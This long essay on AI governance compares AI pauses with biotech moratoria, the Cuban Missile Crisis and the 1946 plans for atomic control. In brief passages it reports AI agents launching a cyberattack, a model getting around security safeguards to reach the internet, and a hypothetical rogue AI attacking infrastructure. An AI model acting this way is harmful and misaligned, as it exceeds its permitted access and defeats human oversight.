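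The university dismissed He Jiankui, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos from 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such work. In 2019 a group of 18 scientists called for a formal global moratorium of perhaps five years, which governments did not adopt. In 2025, as American start-ups were raising money to edit embryos, three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. He Jiankui's breach led to stronger laws in China, but the children were born before anyone could enforce the norm.

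Biologists have tried to act much earlier on mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which are useful in drugs.

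Some of the authors had worked towards making mirror cells but had given it up. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody had a product to lose. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. As of December 2026 nobody has announced making a mirror bacterium, but the restraint is still voluntary. Although the biological weapons treaty forbids making one as a weapon, no treaty forbids making one for research.

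### The AI letters

The best-known request for a pause in AI was also an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

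The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) named Asilomar as the precedent for the pause. It proposed using the amount of computation in a training run to define which work the pause covered, and argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The letter itself listed human cloning, germline modification and gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had paused. The last two were weak precedents by then, since He Jiankui had already edited embryos and the United States had resumed gain-of-function funding in 2017.

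No major company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. Most of Berg's committee did the research themselves and could begin by stopping their own experiments, whereas few of the 2023 signatories ran the training they wanted to halt. In October 2025 the institute organised a broader statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which drew more than 50,000 signatures according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The prohibition would end only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work was safe.

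On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the next letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Willison counted 1,324 signers a few days later. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

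But the signatories' request was more modest than the one in the 2023 letter. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation to coordinate, not an immediate change of pace. The signatories said they were cautious because every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

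### The delays of 2026

OpenAI had by then begun to halt work on its own models. It first did so in July, after its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, launched a cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face. In September it paused the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that this decision came hours after the company disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Earlier that month, Pachocki had written in a post, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI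 race* (2026), that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an accident. He said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models.

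The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the 14-day pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay. If Anthropic kept up the delay throughout the period of rapid automation, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later in the group's model, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

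Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecasters' estimate, because he was describing how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals and they were estimating how much extra time the delay gives the world. A company acting alone can lose a lot of ground while giving the world very little extra time.

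Outsiders also struggle to check that a delay is real. After *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of the usual cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Neither could point to a record that would settle the matter. The biologists of 1974 had no inspectors either, but an academic who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result.

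### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He proposes instead a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
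- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

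He would let states pass stronger laws in most areas and leave companies liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts the essay's underlying strategy, which is for Anthropic to stay at the front so that competitors copy its safety practices. He argues that this also encourages them to race.

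The last element resembles Asilomar's rule that containment should match the estimated risk, and it has the same weakness of depending on someone's estimate. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of the science. The biologists' estimates were guesses too, but the NIH could test them on mice in a sealed laboratory. A test of whether people would lose control of a far more capable AI system is harder to contain, as OpenAI's experience over the summer showed.

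Lifland's group likes the waiting period but would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. In its model, a waiting period that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which the group considers far too short. It thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China. It recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with Beijing. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

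### Who could enforce a pause

Funders and journals had power over biologists because academic scientists need grants to do their work and publications to get credit for it. Frontier AI companies don't need grants or publications. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and a company can sell access to a model without publishing how it works. Investors could in principle withhold money as the NIH did, but they would give up the profits they invested for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes company leaders who agree that AI may soon need to slow down, though none can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors.

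The US government has shown that it can make companies withhold AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. To police training, officials would probably have to monitor the chips and data centres used for it. Vermeer finds that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical assets like these, because information is much harder to control. The government would also have to want a pause, and in September, after agreeing with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

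Professional disapproval might help sustain a pause. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, examined geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and concluded that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators back those norms. Regulators have reason to be careful because people blame them for approving something harmful and give them little credit for approving something good. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, decide for themselves when their pauses end, and they profit from restarting.

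Korzekwa also gives reasons to expect norms to be less effective in AI. Scientists have most influence over a technology early on, when few people have built careers in it. Mirror biology is roughly at that stage now, but AI is past it. An inspector can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. And a norm that most people follow may not be enough. He Jiankui's breach directly affected three children, but one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case a single developer who ignored the pause could defeat its purpose.

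## Agreement after a near-disaster: the Cuban Missile Crisis

The biologists of 1974 paused their experiments before anyone was harmed, but American and Soviet leaders accepted hardly any limits on their nuclear weapons until after October 1962, when a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba nearly led to war. Within ten months they had agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. This sequence is encouraging for anyone who expects governments to control AI after a bad enough scare, but relying on it is risky. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues that Washington and Beijing should copy the Soviet-American line before a comparable crisis involving AI.

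### Missiles, quarantine and letters

In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which American-backed exiles had tried to overthrow the year before, and to narrow the American lead in long-range missiles. Only a few dozen Soviet missiles could reach the United States from Soviet soil, while American Jupiter missiles in Turkey could already reach the Soviet Union. The Soviets had many shorter-range missiles, which could hit Washington from Cuba.

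On 14 October a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed the launch sites. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on the 16th and kept the discovery secret for six days while he and his advisers argued about what to do. Many of them at first favoured bombing the sites, and the military chiefs also wanted to be ready to invade. But the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Soviet crews might fire any that survived. Kennedy chose to stop further weapons from reaching Cuba by sea. He called this a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. He announced it on television on 22 October, and the navy began enforcing it two days later.

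Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. The quarantine gave both leaders time, but it didn't remove the missiles already in Cuba, where crews kept preparing the launchers. The US Strategic Air Command, which controlled American long-range bombers and missiles, went to a higher alert than at any other time in the Cold War.

In a private letter on 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, in which Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey.

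### What the leaders did not order on 27 October

By Saturday 27 October both leaders were looking for a way out, but neither fully controlled his own forces. Late that morning a Soviet anti-aircraft crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not approved the attack; generals on the island ordered it when they could not reach their commander. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the air force would bomb any anti-aircraft site that shot down a U-2. They now assumed that Moscow was escalating deliberately, and several wanted to go ahead, but Kennedy held back.

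Another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had taken off from Alaska to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests near the North Pole. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters went up to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

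In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped small practice charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The destroyers' crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Pentagon had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. Their batteries were running down, the temperature in parts of the boat had passed 45°C, and they could not tell whether war had begun.

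*Sixty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Ruhl, 2022) gives the popular version of what happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, vetoed it. Without Arkhipov on board, Savitsky might have had the two other votes he needed. This version relies mostly on Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59. Orlov recalled decades later that Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo before Arkhipov and others calmed him down.

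Some other veterans of the submarine force doubted that it went so far. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft dazzled the officers on the bridge with searchlights and fired past them, which Savitsky could have mistaken for an attack. The veterans also disagreed about whether their orders let them use the torpedo without permission from Moscow. Nobody can now establish how close Savitsky came to firing. But he had a nuclear weapon on board and was out of contact with his government, and the Americans harassing him did not know the risk they were taking.

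### The warheads Washington did not know about

Kennedy's advisers knew even less about the Soviet army in Cuba. It had about 42,000 troops there, but they thought it had perhaps 10,000. It also had nearly 100 tactical (battlefield) nuclear warheads for its short-range rockets, coastal cruise missiles and light bombers. American analysts had seen some of the launchers in photographs but had no evidence of nuclear warheads for them on the island.

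The Pentagon was preparing to invade Cuba within days if Khrushchev did not give way. Moscow had told its commander in Cuba on 22 October not to use nuclear weapons, and repeated the order on the 27th. But the tactical warheads had no locks to stop local officers from disobeying, and those officers might have lost contact with Moscow during an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, learned about the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992. He thought if Soviet troops had used them on an invading force, the United States would almost certainly have responded with nuclear weapons.

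### The bargain and how the Americans checked it

On the evening of the 27th, Kennedy wrote to accept the offer in Khrushchev's first letter and did not mention the Jupiters. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in person that those missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided that the Soviets never mentioned the promise. The next morning Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba and ship them home.

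The public terms were that Khrushchev would give up his missiles under UN supervision in return for an end to the quarantine and a promise not to invade Cuba. The Americans removed the Jupiters in April 1963 and denied for years that there had been a trade. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. Secrecy made the concession much easier for Kennedy, because in a public trade he would have appeared to be bargaining away an ally's defences under threat. But it also led many Americans to believe that he had won by toughness alone.

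Khrushchev had agreed to inspections without consulting Castro, who heard about the settlement from news reports. Castro refused to let inspectors in, even after the acting UN secretary-general, U Thant, flew to Havana to persuade him. American and Soviet negotiators in New York found a substitute that required no access to the island. Soviet crews carried the missiles home on the open decks of cargo ships and pulled back the covers at sea, while American ships and aircraft came close enough to photograph them. The Americans counted 42 missiles, which matched the Soviet declaration. They had spotted only 33 in Cuba, so they could not confirm from their own surveillance that the declaration was complete.

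Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev agreed to take back his light bombers as well. U-2s continued to photograph Cuba. Kennedy's promise not to invade remained conditional because inspectors never went there, but he and his successors kept it.

The Americans could count missiles at sea because each was more than 20 metres long. They had no comparable way to count warheads, and the tactical warheads stayed in Cuba until 1 December. Khrushchev at first meant to let the Cubans have them, and sent his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, to Havana. After three weeks of difficult talks with Castro, Mikoyan decided on his own judgement that handing them over would be too dangerous, and told Castro, falsely, that a Soviet law forbade it. Had they stayed, Cuba might have become a nuclear power without Washington noticing.

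### The hotline and the test ban

Slow messages had made the crisis more dangerous. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022) reports that communications between the two leaders took 11 hours. Dobrynin's embassy sent its cables to Moscow by commercial telegraph, and Dobrynin, quoted by Ruhl, recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat "with some girl". Khrushchev broadcast his last letters partly because radio was faster.

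On 20 June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a permanent link, the hotline, which opened at the end of August. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, one by cable through London and Scandinavia and the other by radio through Tangier, rather than the red telephone people often imagine. Each side typed in its own language, which gave the other time to translate accurately and think before replying. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off towards the fighting. The Soviets could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had taken off, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to help the ship.

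Ruhl notes that leaders also used the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He concedes that its overall value is hard to judge, because most of the messages are secret and we can't know how the crises would have gone without it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches.

The hotline was a confidence-building measure, which reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build, while the test ban did impose a limit. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained, and that negotiators would soon meet in Moscow. They finished a treaty in less than two weeks in July. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, and it took effect that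 October.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests if the radioactive debris stays within the testing state's borders. The negotiators left these tests out of the ban because they could not agree on how to tell them from earthquakes or on how many inspections to allow. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

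### Older plans and growing arsenals

Much of this was under way before the crisis. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had led to test-ban talks in 1958, and the nuclear powers had observed an informal moratorium on testing until the Soviets broke it in September 1961. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty with nearly the same scope as the one they signed a year later, but the Soviets rejected it.

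Khrushchev accepted nearly the same terms after the crisis that he had rejected before it, which is good evidence that the crisis made some difference. But he had other reasons to change his mind. Both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose from stopping. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, whose delegates were in Moscow that July for separate talks that were failing. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to take political risks for an agreement that diplomats had already worked out. If the crisis had come in 1957, before the test-ban talks began, a treaty within ten months would have been very unlikely.

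Kennedy had also tried to improve control over his own weapons. Thousands of American nuclear weapons were in Europe, many assigned to allied forces, and visitors from Congress in 1960 had found some with little protection beyond a single American guard. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for these weapons. Each lock blocks part of the arming mechanism until someone enters the right code, so a soldier or an ally who seized the weapon could not readily use it. Installing the locks took years, so when the crisis began, Kennedy had to send the American crews with the Jupiters a special order to disable the warheads if anyone tried to fire the missiles without his permission.

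None of these steps slowed the build-up of weapons. In 1962 the United States had about 25,500 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one grew to roughly 40,000 by 1986. Both countries tested more after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had worried the public most, but left designers free to keep developing weapons.

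The crisis may even have encouraged the Soviet build-up. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet diplomat who negotiated the withdrawal in New York, told his American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. He concluded that Moscow had lost because it had fewer weapons, a lesson as understandable as Kennedy's about avoiding such confrontations.

### Learning or luck

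Allison thinks the leaders learned from the danger. Kennedy told his brother that the chance of nuclear war had been between one in three and even, and Allison finds nothing in later research to suggest that war was less likely. On Allison's account, Kennedy concluded that a nuclear power must never force a rival to choose between humiliation and war, and that it must accept limits itself to get the other side to accept them. Later presidents applied these lessons in treaties on missiles and missile defences and in the effort to keep other states from getting the bomb. Washington and Moscow had serious confrontations after 1962, but neither again secretly put missiles so close to the other.

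In a 1969 article, Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". He thought that the quarantine was too weak and gave the Soviets time to get the missiles ready, and that a poor policy happened to succeed. The historian Martin Sherwin also credits luck, but for nearly opposite reasons. In *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), he argues that neither leader could control what his forces did, and that the world escaped nuclear war partly because Arkhipov happened to be on B-59.

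The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas makes the most general form of the argument in his 2017 article *The unbearable lightness of luck*. He says that officials and scholars who credit good management for every avoided war become overconfident about managing the next crisis. They often admit in passing that luck played a part, then give advice as though it had not. If the outcome of the Cuban crisis depended on things nobody controlled, such as a submarine captain's temper, its peaceful end is weak evidence that the leaders' methods were sound.

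One reply is that none of the accidents would have caused a nuclear war by itself. One side would have had to retaliate, and then the other would have had to respond in kind. The political scientist John Mueller thinks both leaders were so determined to avoid war that they would have stopped well short of it. Kennedy's conduct partly supports this view. He did not retaliate for Anderson's death, and he had prepared a further concession in case the private offer failed. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, disclosed in 1987 that a former UN official was ready to ask U Thant to propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba.

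That reply works better for the U-2s, which Kennedy heard about within hours, than for the hidden weapons. His caution could not protect American troops from tactical warheads he did not know about. If he had ordered an invasion, he would have thought he was choosing a conventional war. Mueller's argument also assumes that Kennedy and Khrushchev would have stayed in control after a nuclear explosion at sea or on a Cuban beach, but on 27 October they were already struggling to control much smaller events.

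The two governments could be lucky and still learn from the crisis. The shooting down of Anderson's plane frightened both leaders and helped persuade Khrushchev to accept Kennedy's terms quickly. But people can learn only from the dangers they notice. Everyone could see that messages between the governments had been too slow, and the two governments fixed this within a year. The Americans did not learn about the tactical warheads or B-59's torpedo for decades, and no agreement of 1963 dealt with them. A government that waits for an AI accident before deciding what to regulate would face the same difficulty, because the accident that gets attention may not be the one that came closest to disaster.

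### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have begun to copy the hotline before any comparable crisis. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held the first session in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. American officials then proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

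Both governments announced terms after President Xi's state visit later that month. In the Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agree to establish an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, whose next exchange "will occur in November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text is almost the same, but it says "by November 2026" and replaces AI with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text does not use it.

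Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz observes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 agreement, by contrast, had an annex specifying the routes, equipment and languages.

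It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI there on 19 November, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes neither man on a session of the dialogue or a working channel. It reports only that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

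The next day, Bessent gave a more specific account, which also left out the dialogue and the channel. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would go further than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so the evidence for one is Bessent's statement.

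Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues for judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. At best they would make each side more transparent to the other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation in a crisis. Events support this reading, since in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres.

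A channel could still be valuable. Ruhl imagines an American military drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the Chinese might mistake the malfunction for an attack. A quick explanation would help for the same reason Johnson's message did in 1967. Ruhl's other example is an AI system in a third country that starts acquiring money and trying to break into critical infrastructure. An explanation would not be enough then, and the two governments might have only minutes to work out how to stop the system.

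A hotline would help only if both sides answered it. The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military one since 2008. American officials reportedly used the military line in 2020 to assure a worried Chinese army that no attack was coming. But Ruhl points out that China has often ignored such lines, including in 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, which might help if they use it.

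Unlike the Soviet-American line, the AI channel also depends on companies. They run most advanced AI systems, and a government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows about. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese bank in July instead of Hugging Face, Washington would have depended on OpenAI to notice, understand and report the attack before Beijing drew its own conclusions. Amodei's proposal to legally require companies to disclose serious incidents would therefore help the channel work, even though he designed it for domestic regulation.

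## International ownership: the 1946 plans for atomic energy

The hotline and the test ban of 1963 left each government in charge of its own nuclear industry. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had proposed that an international body take over and run the dangerous parts of that industry in every country. The plan failed within a year, but it still influences people who want governments to build advanced AI through a single shared project.

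In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons and that there was no adequate military defence against them. The Soviet Union joined them in asking for a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position, and the committee recruited five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and flood-control agency. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer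 and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

The consultants decided unanimously that the obvious plan, which they considered first, could not work. Under that plan, each country would run its own atomic industry, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors to check.

Their first reason was that most of the industry is dual-use. An inspector at a uranium mine or a reactor would see a lawful business and would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. He would also need to know as much as the engineers he was checking, because he would struggle to search for a factory that worked on a principle he didn't know.

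The consultants doubted that people with the knowledge to be inspectors would take the job. They had an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the kind then operating at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would question people of any rank and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else would.

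The consultants also thought the arrangement would create the danger it was meant to prevent. If every country could lawfully produce fissile material, each would suspect the others of preparing to switch to making bombs, and that suspicion would give it a strong reason to begin its own secret work. The consultants still considered inspection essential, but they wanted to make the inspectors' task much easier.

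### What the Authority would own

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of a bomb-maker's three main problems, which were getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making a weapon. By that test they listed four dangerous activities:

- mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into another bomb material
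- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives.

A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would have a worldwide monopoly on all four. It would own or lease the deposits, run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, and take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford in Washington State. Governments and companies could do everything else under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers and research in small reactors. After some years, they could also be licensed to generate power with fissile material leased from the Authority. The Authority's own reactors would produce electricity as a by-product, and the consultants expected them to supply about half of all atomic power.

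The monopoly would have made violations much easier to recognise. Nobody would have to prove what a government intended to do with its uranium, because opening a mine would itself be illegal. The Authority's staff would also learn a good deal while prospecting for ore or advising the operators of licensed reactors. The consultants thought able scientists would want to join an organisation that was developing a new industry, whereas a pure inspectorate might attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. The consultants also wanted the Authority to study bombs, so that no government could surprise it with a new design.

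### A year's warning

The Authority's plants would have to be located within countries, whose governments could seize them. The consultants admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the facilities on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would be obvious at once, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that the aggressor would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to have much effect on a war.

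The estimate depended partly on denaturing, mixing fissile material with a chemically identical isotope that makes it hard to use in a bomb. The public mistook this for a simple technical solution, and on 9 April the State Department (1946) released a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. Separating the isotopes again would require a smaller version of the Oak Ridge plant, which would probably take one to three years to build and put to use. But a country that already had a secret plant would need only months. Denaturing therefore guaranteed a year's warning only if somebody could rule out hidden plants.

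Denaturing was also less effective for plutonium than for uranium. Diluting enriched uranium with uranium-238 makes it useless for bombs until someone enriches it again, and governments later disposed of surplus weapons uranium this way. Plutonium mixed with its other isotopes is harder to use in a weapon, but a capable designer can still use it.

### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. In the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which he gave to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work but made the plan harsher towards violators. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

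- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property
- interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its licence.

Each of the five great powers could veto action by the UN Security Council. Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to veto action against a violator, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly. He also wanted to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

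Baruch's plan would take effect in stages. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium early on and bring them under its control. The United States would wait until the control system was working and the penalties were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and shared everything it knew about producing atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its territory while the United States had still given up very little, and Washington could abandon the process at any point before the last stage.

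On this point, Baruch's terms differed little from the more generous ones he inherited, although historians often contrast the two. Barnard and colleagues also put control of raw materials first. They left the date for ending bomb production to later negotiation, and reassured readers that the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. They did expect the United States to share some secret theory at the start. Acheson's committee calculated that this might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme.

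### The Soviet reply and the vote

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a convention against making, possessing or using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and work on enforcing the ban, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

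Other delegates pressed Gromyko on enforcement. The Dutch representative, Eelco van Kleffens, reviewed earlier conventions against particular weapons that governments had broken, as Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records. At a private meeting at the end of July, Gromyko said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* quotes him as saying that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

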